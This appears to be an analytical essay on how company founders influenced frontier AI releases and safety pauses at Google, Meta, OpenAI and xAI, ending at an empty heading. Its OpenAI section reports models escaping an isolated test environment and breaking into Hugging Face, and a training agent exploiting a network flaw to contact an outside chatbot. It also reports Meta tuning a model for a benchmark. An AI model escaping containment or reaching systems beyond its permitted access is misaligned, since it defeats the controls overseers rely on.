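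Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that Hassabis's new title meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Five of Cai's sources said Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and another said he had dealt with Google's cloud business on DeepMind's behalf even before he moved to California. Hassabis also wrote to staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Google was giving formal authority to the person who already had real authority.

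At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that the reorganisation would also move several nontechnical teams from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, two people told Cai. Dean, Vinyals and others had given people in their teams unusual freedom to pursue research with no direct connection to Gemini, according to three sources. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research.

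Losing that freedom could help Gemini in the short run, since the people and chips might go to it instead. The harm would show up later, and perhaps not in any figure that Google publishes. The transformer came out of Google research that was not aimed at building a chatbot.

Accounts differ on why Hassabis moved. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on shaping the future of AGI. According to OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times article, the change had been in preparation for months and followed frustration with Hassabis among Google's executives. King of Computer Media's *Google AI leadership shake-up* (2026), another summary of the same article, gives the free release of AlphaFold as one source of tension, because it cost a lot and earned almost nothing. It also reports that people close to Hassabis said he was relieved,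 since he could keep a good deal of influence without moving to the United States. As a second-hand summary on a small technology site, it deserves less weight than the rest. These accounts could all be true, since Hassabis may have wanted to give up a job that his colleagues also wanted him to give up.

Some engineers had already noticed the contrast between the two founders. One told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the office where the Gemini team worked, whereas Brin was visibly there and working hard. Google replied that Hassabis was based in London, covered both time zones and regularly visited California. The contrast reflects geography as well as leadership, because Brin lives near the office and Hassabis would have had to fly there.

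So the influence of Google's founder grew while that of DeepMind's founder shrank. Hassabis's authority rested on his technical standing and a post that Google could redefine, while Brin's rests on votes and a board seat that no executive can take away. Brin did not necessarily push Hassabis out, since Hassabis had reportedly stepped back from managing Gemini in 2023, when Brin was only beginning to get involved. DeepMind's autonomy had also been shrinking since Google bought it in 2014, and Brin had little to do with AI for most of that time.

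In his message, Pichai gave oversight of Gemini to Kavukcuoglu, who reports to him. Google did not give it to Brin, although King of Computer Media's headline says that he "regains oversight" of it. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Brin to staff that day. Brin may have helped bring the changes about, but he does not appear in the new structure and so is not accountable for how it turns out.

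### The missing flagship and Gemini 4

At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Pichai said the next major model would arrive in June. Nearly everyone expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google missed June and then a date in mid-July, and by August it had missed three deadlines, according to Nolan. A Google spokesperson said in August that the model was in testing, but Google never released it.

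| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| May 2026 | Pichai promises the next major model for June |
| June and July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro misses its dates |
| 21 July 2026 | Google announces three smaller Flash models |
| Late July 2026 | Google says that it is pre-training Gemini 4 |
| 5 August 2026 | Google announces the reorganisation |
| 30 September 2026 | A small group of cybersecurity partners gets Gemini 4 Argon |
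| 13 October 2026 | Argon becomes generally available to cloud customers |
| 10 to 18 November 2026 | Three more Gemini 4 models follow: Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |

Google had slightly more at the top of its range than the table suggests. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an intermediate model. But the strongest model Google had fully released by August was Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Hill-Smith told Nolan that it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on his company's index of overall performance.

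Neither Cai nor Nolan reports who decided to hold back Gemini 3.5 Pro after its poor results in internal tests. The decision bears on how much Brin controls, because he had defended imperfect releases in 2024. He may have changed his mind, or someone may have overruled him. He may also have seen a difference between a model that makes odd mistakes and one that performs worse than its competitors. People may forgive a novel product for being unreliable, but a flagship model that ranks fifth gives customers a reason to try four other companies first.

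Google had meanwhile started pre-training the successor, Gemini 4. It announced this when it reported its second-quarter results, which was the first time it had mentioned the model publicly, according to Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. In August, FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* put the median date for general availability at 15 June 2027, with only a 10% chance of a release before 15 March. The forecast allowed for delays caused by the upheaval at DeepMind.

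It was much too pessimistic. In late September Kavukcuoglu told a conference that Gemini 4 was close, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. On 30 September Google released the first version, Argon, to a limited group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Google also put Argon through the American government's voluntary pre-release process. In July it had similarly restricted a Flash model built to find and repair software vulnerabilities, offering it at first only to governments and trusted partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models, including a security tool*).

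Reports of Argon's performance conflicted from the first day. Google said the model led on certain coding and office-work benchmarks and beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several. Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at DeepMind, said many employees had been relying on it for their hardest coding and research problems. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) presents these claims alongside a Bloomberg report from the same day, in which unnamed sources said some employees had found the model lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate.

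These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In a company of Google's size, many people can rely on a model while some find it disappointing, and an engineer who also uses Claude or GPT-6 at home has a high standard to compare it with. Benchmarks don't settle the matter, but Google's willingness to sell Argon to any cloud customer thirteen days later is more informative. Google had refused to release Gemini 3.5 Pro after poor results, so its decision to sell Argon suggests that the people who saw all the tests thought it was good enough.

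Google soon released the other versions, giving its cloud customers four Gemini 4 models in 36 days after most of a year without a new flagship. Google Cloud describes Carbon as a frontier model for complex tasks, Hydrogen as built for speed and efficiency, and Neon as a fast model for coding and reasoning. By early December, anyone could use Hydrogen in the Gemini app and in Search, while Carbon was limited to AI Ultra subscribers in the app, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

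### Explaining the delay and the recovery

Two of Cai's sources blamed Google's lag on a shortage of computing capacity and on disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which together left too little capacity for coding. Google declined to comment on this. The shortage cannot explain much by itself, because every frontier lab is short of chips and Google has the advantage of designing its own. But when chips are short, project leaders have to compete for them, and the projects with the most powerful defenders go ahead. In 2025 those were chat and search.

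A founder could make the most difference if this explanation is right. Equals can argue for months, while someone they all want to please can settle the argument in an afternoon. He may settle it wrongly, but by the spring of 2026 Google clearly needed better coding models, and the hard part was getting several leaders to give up chips for them.

Four of Cai's sources also blamed bureaucracy for Google's slow releases. That explanation fits Google's slow response to rivals' coding tools better than it fits the delay of its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was late because it did badly in tests. Having fewer committees would not have made the model better. Google had the same bureaucracy when it launched Gemini 3 and put it into Search on the same day.

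Company sources quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) said low morale was also part of the problem. One of Nolan's engineers said that 60-hour weeks had gone on for a long time and people were burning out. Brin had recommended 60-hour weeks in a February 2025 memo. If exhaustion slowed the work, his pressure on staff may have been a cause of the delay he was trying to end. Staff had other reasons to be unhappy, including a Pentagon contract that led some to resign, so his share of the blame is uncertain.

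The timing rules out some explanations for the recovery. Google was already pre-training Gemini 4 when it announced the reorganisation, and it gave Argon to its first users 56 days later. The engineers had already chosen the model's design and most of its training data, so Kavukcuoglu's promotion and the departure of Dean and Vinyals came too late to affect those choices. These changes could still have affected the later training and the release date.

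Brin's campaign began earlier. By August he had been pressing key staff for several months, so his demands could have influenced both the plan for Gemini 4 and its later training. He and Kavukcuoglu are both possible causes of the recovery. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu was already leading the work on Gemini 4 before his promotion. But he had also been in charge of model development during the summer when Google neglected coding, so neither man's presence alone can explain both the failure and the recovery. Something must have changed in between, and the simplest explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI had made the mistake impossible to ignore.

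Alphabet's spending on infrastructure had also grown, so much that its cash flow turned negative for the first time, SiliconANGLE noted. Pichai told analysts in July that the company would keep adding capacity to relieve the chip shortage. More chips would have helped Gemini 4 under any leader. One source told Cai that senior people in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their quarrel with DeepMind over how to share chips.

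Executives including Pichai said in 2026 that Google was at the frontier in video generation, where nobody has reported Brin intervening, even while it trailed in coding. Google could therefore build leading models without a founder's special attention, at least where its teams had the resources and agreed on the goal. The coding effort had lacked both resources and agreement, which Brin could plausibly supply faster than the normal process would have. He most likely helped Google correct a serious mistake some months sooner. Showing that Gemini 4 would have been a worse model without him would require evidence about particular decisions he changed, and the only such decision on record was described by a single unnamed person.

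## Meta: Mark Zuckerberg takes charge of AI

Zuckerberg runs Meta and controls most of its shareholder votes, so when he lost confidence in the company's AI team in 2025, he could replace it. Brin had less power at Google, where he had to persuade people who did not report to him.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Huang and Palazzolo reported in *Llama 4's Rocky Debut* that technical snags had delayed them slightly. The models looked strong at first. LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, ranked a version of Maverick as the best open model. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version".

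Developers could not download that version. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta had tuned it specifically for the test, The Decoder reported. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was describing other people's work, since he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama.

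The largest version, Behemoth, was still in training at the launch. By May, Meta had postponed it until autumn or later, and senior executives were blaming the Llama 4 team, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Meta didn't comment, and had never publicly promised a release date. It did not release Behemoth that year. According to lzwjava's *Llama 4s Hype Meets Development Reality*, an AI-generated web page and so a weak source, Meta stopped testing the model in July because it performed poorly.

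Meta's leaders explain the failure differently. Bosworth blames the all-out effort on Llama 3, which used up the longer-term research that Llama 4 needed. Zuckerberg blames how he organised the work. He says he built the team like the ones behind Instagram's recommendations, with hundreds of people or more working in parallel, but a language model needs a small group working closely together. In *扎克伯格谈Muse*, 龙 quotes him calling the aftermath the scariest moment. According to Windows Central, LeCun thinks Zuckerberg pushed the team to move too fast, and says product teams passed over new ideas from research in favour of safe, proven ones.

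These explanations are compatible, and each leaves Zuckerberg with some responsibility. He was chief executive throughout, so he was partly repairing his own mistakes.

### Buying a new team

Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice in April 2025. One was Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old co-founder of Scale AI, which supplies labelled training data to AI labs. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Wang advised him to rely on a small number of very good people and to be willing to start again, Witman reports.

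Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. The deal took five or six weeks, Wang said in an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). The shares carry no votes, as Fortune (2026) notes, so Meta did not get control of Scale AI. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer, and Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" in a memo to staff.

Zuckerberg and Wang then recruited from rival labs, with pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including stock. Of the first eleven researchers, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the hardware company Sesame, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*.

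The offers seem less strange when compared with the cost of the chips. A $100 million pay package is about 0.14% of the $72.2 billion Meta spent on capital projects in 2025. A researcher who made even a small part of that equipment more productive could be worth that much. But Meta could not know in advance which researchers would do so, and some soon left, including Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive who went to OpenAI after seven months.

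### A lab around the founder

On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025). The new division combined the Llama teams, the AI product teams, the older research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) and a new unit to develop the next generation of models. Wang led it with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. In August, Meta split the division into four teams. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* reports that this was the fourth overhaul in six months and quotes a Meta scientist joking, "One more reorg and everything will be fixed".

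TBD Lab, the unit that builds Meta's main models, has about 100 researchers in a part of the company's headquarters that staff need special badges to enter. Wang and Zuckerberg both have offices inside, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge*, which draws on interviews with current and former employees and associates of Wang.

Zuckerberg also took more direct control of Meta's chips. The two heads of Meta Compute, the group in charge of infrastructure, report directly to him, according to eWeek's *Trump Insider Dina Powell McCormick Joins Meta as President*. He can hear a researcher's request for chips in the lab and give the order to the people who run the data centres, whereas Google's divisions compete for chips. This makes decisions faster, but leaves fewer people who can tell him that a project doesn't deserve the chips.

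At an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times to tell him that the next model had to be good. If it wasn't, she said, the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms". By Wang's account, she was pressing him to make the bet succeed, and he doesn't mention her trying to stop it.

### FAIR and Yann LeCun

LeCun, who had founded FAIR and spent twelve years at Meta, had long argued that large language models would never reason and plan as people do. At FAIR he worked instead on world models, which learn how the physical world behaves from video and spatial data (Financial Times, *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit*). After the reorganisation he had to report to Wang instead of Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*). That autumn Meta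 also cut 600 AI jobs, including some at FAIR. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes the cuts to Zuckerberg.

LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company that would develop world models. He said he was leaving because he thought Meta's new recruits were committed to a technology that was a dead end for reaching superintelligence, and because staying had become "politically difficult". He described Wang as a quick learner with no research experience, and said of the new reporting line, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

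He gave a fuller account at a conference in 2026. He said that Zuckerberg and Bosworth had backed his world-model work, but that in 2025 Zuckerberg created TBD Lab as a bridge between FAIR and the Llama teams, and FAIR was drawn into the lab's short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he says he is still on good terms with both men.

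By this account, FAIR lost its freedom because Zuckerberg set an urgent goal for everyone else, not because he rejected LeCun's research. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that people search less for new ideas when a superior is likely to choose for them. Their model also suggests that this does a company less harm while it is copying its rivals. If LeCun is right about language models, though, Meta gave up its best alternative so that it could catch up a year or so sooner; otherwise, it lost a famous scientist whose work would not have improved its main products soon.

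Meta's AI research has since moved closer to its products. In June 2026 Meta made the computer scientist Dawn Song its head of AI research, and she described the next frontier as agents that are "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

### From open weights to closed models

Zuckerberg himself made Meta the best-known Western supporter of open weights. In 2023, its leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and LeCun and Bosworth were strongly in favour. LeCun recalls Zuckerberg finally saying, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

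Meta's next family of models, Muse, began with a proprietary model, Muse Spark, although Zuckerberg promised that the family would include new open models, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported. By August he had opened some Muse models and published a 6,500-word essay on AI, according to StationLM, a machine-written summary that deserves little weight. In a September interview with Alex Heath, translated in 虎嗅网's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026), he still argued that spreading powerful AI widely makes it safer because people can then check one another's power.

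Several people told the Financial Times that Wang had pressed for more emphasis on proprietary models. Zuckerberg could have refused, as he could have refused to open Llama 2, so he at least accepted the change. There is no account of the moment he decided, and his public support for openness suggests he did not see the change as permanent. Meta also had a commercial reason to keep its best models in-house. It rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Bosworth told Kantrowitz that having a competitive model of its own limits what those companies can charge.

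The table shows how firmly each change can be attributed to Zuckerberg.

| Change | Evidence that Zuckerberg decided it |
|---|---|
| Recruiting Wang | Both men describe it publicly |
| Creating Meta Superintelligence Labs | His own memo |
| Sidelining the Llama 4 team | LeCun's account; Zuckerberg says he was prepared to rebuild the team |
| Creating TBD Lab | LeCun's account; the Financial Times credits Wang with assembling it |
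| Moving LeCun under Wang | Inferred from the new structure |
| Cutting 600 AI jobs | SiliconANGLE attributes it to him |
| Keeping Muse Spark closed | Inferred; several people say Wang argued for it |

### The Muse models

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had delayed its new models because they performed worse than rivals' (cited in Peers, *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*). Meta released Muse Spark the next month, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. Meta admitted that the model was weak at coding and long agentic tasks. One former employee told the Financial Times that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar" for it. Meta replied that Wang had built one of the industry's strongest research teams in less than a year.

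The model was also less of a fresh start than Meta had suggested. TBD Lab tried to write an entirely new training codebase but ran into trouble, and Muse Spark ended up using code and data from Llama 4. Staff from the Llama team were annoyed when Wang said the lab had built it "from scratch". The lab had also used other companies' open models in training, including Chinese ones.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
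|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark |
| July | Muse Image, an image generator |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| 8 September | The Muse personal agent, in the United States |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full |
| By 9 November | Muse Ember, a low-cost model |

Muse Wonder was the first of these that Meta called frontier-class. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis scored it at 44 on its Intelligence Index in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. OpenAI had the second-placed model in November. The 44 is for Muse Wonder alone, so Meta's best model may be closer to the leaders than that. Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task, which matters because Meta wants to give an agent to billions of people.

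In August Meta had ranked ahead of Google's strongest fully released model on the same index. Meta kept improving, but Google released Gemini 4 and the other leaders improved too.

The agent, also called Muse, has done better than the models. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it runs on a virtual computer in Meta's data centres, where it can use websites and the user's accounts, and a separate system called Sentinel blocks risky actions or asks the user to approve them. People downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 21 October Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Not all of them will be regular users, and Meta attracts people with a generous free allowance. Still, as recently as July, Zuckerberg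 had said Meta's work on agents was going more slowly than he had hoped.

Zuckerberg says that he, Friedman and Wang put together an early version of the agent at home from open-source tools. Wang gives more of the credit to Friedman, whose enthusiasm for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, persuaded Wang to try it. They began work on a prototype in February and had one within two weeks. A team of fewer than 200 people then spent seven months making it reliable, testing it against a list of more than a hundred abilities.

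The plan for an agent also affected how Meta trained its models. Zuckerberg thinks a personal agent has to learn discretion from pre-training onward. For example, an agent booking a restaurant may know that its user is pregnant, but should not mention it without a reason. He believes labs focused on coding agents tend to overlook this. A founder who decides what a product should do can influence research without choosing any training methods, because the researchers then know what the model has to be good at.

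### Zuckerberg's working day

Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said in April 2026 that Zuckerberg had moved his desk into the AI lab and was "coding all day long". She said he felt he had to understand the work at that level to make the model as strong as possible, according to Semafor's *Zuckerberg has ‘moved his desk’ to the AI lab, Meta president says* (2026).

Other reports suggest Zuckerberg did less coding. *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, cites one person who said he spent five to ten hours a week writing code for AI projects and sitting in on technical reviews. Orosz's *Mark Zuckerberg is back to writing code after a two-decade hiatus* cites unnamed sources who said he had submitted three changes to Meta's shared code and relied heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Three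 changes will not have made much difference to a frontier model. The technical reviews probably matter more, since he can hear about a problem there before his managers have decided how to present it.

None of these accounts describes Zuckerberg approving or holding back a particular release. As chief executive he could do either, and Meta probably would not have postponed its first Muse models without his agreement. But the reports of that delay attribute it to poor performance and do not name who decided.

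### Zuckerberg's effect, or money's

The best argument for Zuckerberg's involvement is that Meta lacked a team that worked, and he could supply one faster than anyone else at the company. Meta already had money, chips and researchers when it produced Llama 4, and it planned to spend about $72 billion on capital projects that year, up from $28 billion in 2023. Within three months of the model's release, he had judged his own organisation a failure, found someone to rebuild it and put that person in charge. A hired chief executive might have spent those months defending the old team or looking for a respected researcher the board could not object to. The agent also supports the argument, because he used the technology himself, helped build an early version and had a team turn it into a product within the year.

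The opposing argument is that almost any company would have improved on Llama 4 by doing what Meta did. Meta's capital spending in 2026 could reach about five times the 2023 figure. The company hired people who had already built leading models elsewhere, and it trained Muse Spark with the help of other labs' open models. Zuckerberg has said that enough computing power could reach AGI by brute force. The agent also benefited from Meta's enormous audience, which Bosworth counts among the company's main advantages. Despite all the spending, Muse Wonder was still 21 points behind Claude.

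Zuckerberg also decided how much Meta spent, but large budgets don't require a founder in charge. Alphabet's spending soared too under Pichai, a hired chief executive. A hired executive seems less likely, though, to have paid $14.3 billion for nonvoting shares, largely to recruit a 28-year-old with no research background, and then put him above a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

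Zuckerberg's own effect is easiest to see in that choice, and opinions of it are still divided. LeCun criticized Wang but conceded that "he knows what he doesn't know". Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice-president of AI research at Meta, praised Wang to the Financial Times in nearly the same words. Wang's lab has taken Meta from an embarrassing release to a respectable one in eighteen months. Zuckerberg probably deserves much of the credit for how quickly Meta rebuilt and for the agent. The quality of the models owes more to the chips and people Meta bought, which have not yet brought the company level with the leaders.

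## When founders speed releases up and when they hold them back

Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro and Meta postponed its first Muse models because they did badly in tests, and nobody has reported who made either decision. The record is a little clearer when a founder is chief executive, because he has the authority to decide and often explains the decision himself. But chief executives announce many decisions that other people made, so a founder's name on a statement is weak evidence that he changed the outcome.

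A company may delay a model because it isn't good enough to sell, because it may be dangerous, or because another date would suit the business better. A delay over quality should end when the model improves, whereas a delay over safety should end when the safeguards or the evidence improve, even if the model stays the same. Outsiders can easily confuse quality delays with safety delays. For example, Mills suggested that Google's long wait for Gemini 4 might look better in light of the debate over AI safety, though poor test results had caused much of the delay.

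### GPT-4o and the "code red"

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. That July the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testing took nine days and that executives had wanted to launch before Google.

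Altman could have given the testers more time, but both reports refer only to the company's leaders in general. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that Altman personally brought the launch forward to beat Google and overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death, and the allegation about Altman is one side's account.

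Without Google's event, OpenAI would probably have launched the same model, GPT-4o, some weeks later. OpenAI rated it a medium risk overall, well below the level at which the company's rules would have blocked a release. More time would have made that rating more reliable, but probably would not have changed the decision to release it.

Altman's role is clearer in the "code red" of December 2025. On 1 December, thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3, he told staff in a memo to concentrate on ChatGPT. FinTech Weekly's *OpenAI Slows Internal Projects After Altman Pushes for Major ChatGPT Improvements* describes a shift from adding features to making the core product work as well as users expect. OpenAI delayed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health, and it released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

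Nobody can train a frontier model in ten days, so the memo could have affected only the final work on GPT-5.2 and its release date. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped by concentrating resources but was not the reason the model came out that week. The memo is therefore strong evidence that Altman changed the company's priorities, but weaker evidence that he affected the release date. Without the memo, OpenAI would probably have released a slightly better GPT-5.2 a few weeks later and started selling advertisements sooner.

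In July 2025, by contrast, Altman had postponed OpenAI's promised open-weight model for the second time, without setting a new date. He wrote that the company needed more safety tests and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model less than a month later. His reason fits the difference between the two products, since OpenAI could correct GPT-5.2 after its release but could not correct copies of the open model on other people's computers. The delay also cost OpenAI little, because it did not depend on the open model for revenue.

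### Elon Musk and Grok's safeguards

In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter that asked every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Once he had his own model, he objected more often to safeguards, which he tends to see as censorship. He can decide any release at xAI, and because he controls SpaceX's board, no one there is well placed to stop him.

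xAI's chatbot, Grok, had three embarrassing failures in the first half of 2025 and the weeks after it. In February, users found that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. In May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change, began to publish Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

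The July failure is more closely connected to Musk. In June, he had complained that Grok repeated what the mainstream media said, and he promised to fix this. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. Musk presented the next model, Grok 4, in a livestream on the evening of 9 July, but xAI did not publish a safety report on it until August.

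Musk had publicly asked for a less restrained Grok, but there is no evidence that he wrote or approved the instructions that caused the July posts. He is more clearly responsible for launching on time, because he announced the date and hosted the event. A hired chief executive would probably have waited at least until the company had explained what went wrong.

The image scandal of the following winter did more harm. From late December 2025, X users had Grok edit photographs of real people, including some children, to show them in very little clothing. CNN reported in January 2026, citing one source, that at a staff meeting some weeks earlier Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around the same time, three people who worked on safety at xAI said they were leaving. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. On 14 January, after regulators in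 several countries had intervened, xAI said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

xAI could evidently add the safeguard quickly once it wanted to. Other large companies already had similar limits on their image generators, so a different owner would probably have copied them before launch. One source is thin support for the account of the meeting, but it agrees with Musk's public statements. A former employee gave The Verge a similar account in February, saying that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged".

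Musk has had less success getting models out early. He promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but xAI released it in February 2025. A founder can order staff to spend less time on safety work, but can't get a model's training finished just by ordering it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop the training or drop the release, and it had already done both by the time the document was published.

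The events that led to the document began in July, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each project before letting it resume.

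Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, had no part in the break-in, but on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

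On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

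Altman defended the pause in public. In a TIME interview quoted in Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, he said it was "a good time to slow down". He also said the company's research had found "various degrees of misalignment", meaning models acting against their intended goals. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, he said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

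Altman's statements show that he supported the pause, but not that OpenAI would have skipped it without his support. Under the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Altman could presumably have pressed for a rejection, but he would then have had to explain why OpenAI was ignoring its own published rule weeks after its models had broken into another company. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who is not a founder, also argued for the slowdown when he briefed reporters.

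Earlier in 2026 Altman had also given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres, according to Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. Brockman was taking over daily operations when the pause became public, and he represented the company publicly in the Astra announcement, as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* notes. Either founder may have shaped the decision, but the public record doesn't distinguish their roles from each other's or from Pachocki's.

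OpenAI had reasons besides danger to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in safety and ethics who had recently left, and quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, arguing that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. But both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, which made delay more expensive. In *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026), the journalist Alex Heath found it hard to imagine that the stock market would not have reacted strongly if OpenAI had already been a public company.

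Without the framework and the July break-in, OpenAI would probably have released Astra some weeks earlier. It said the model might be critical, later confirmed that it was, and released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first statement. The company first limited access to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Government officials had also reviewed the model under a voluntary scheme that can give them access for up to 30 days. "We of course did it," Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He predicted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that OpenAI's speed would from then on depend on its advances in safety and alignment.

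The second pause came within three weeks. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to internet access.

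Early news reports linked this pause to unexpected behavior by OpenAI's agents on American government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* noted that the pause became public hours after OpenAI disclosed that behavior. In its later, more detailed account, OpenAI points to the chatbot incident and doesn't attribute the decision to Altman or Brockman. There is no good reason to credit either of them with it.

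### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

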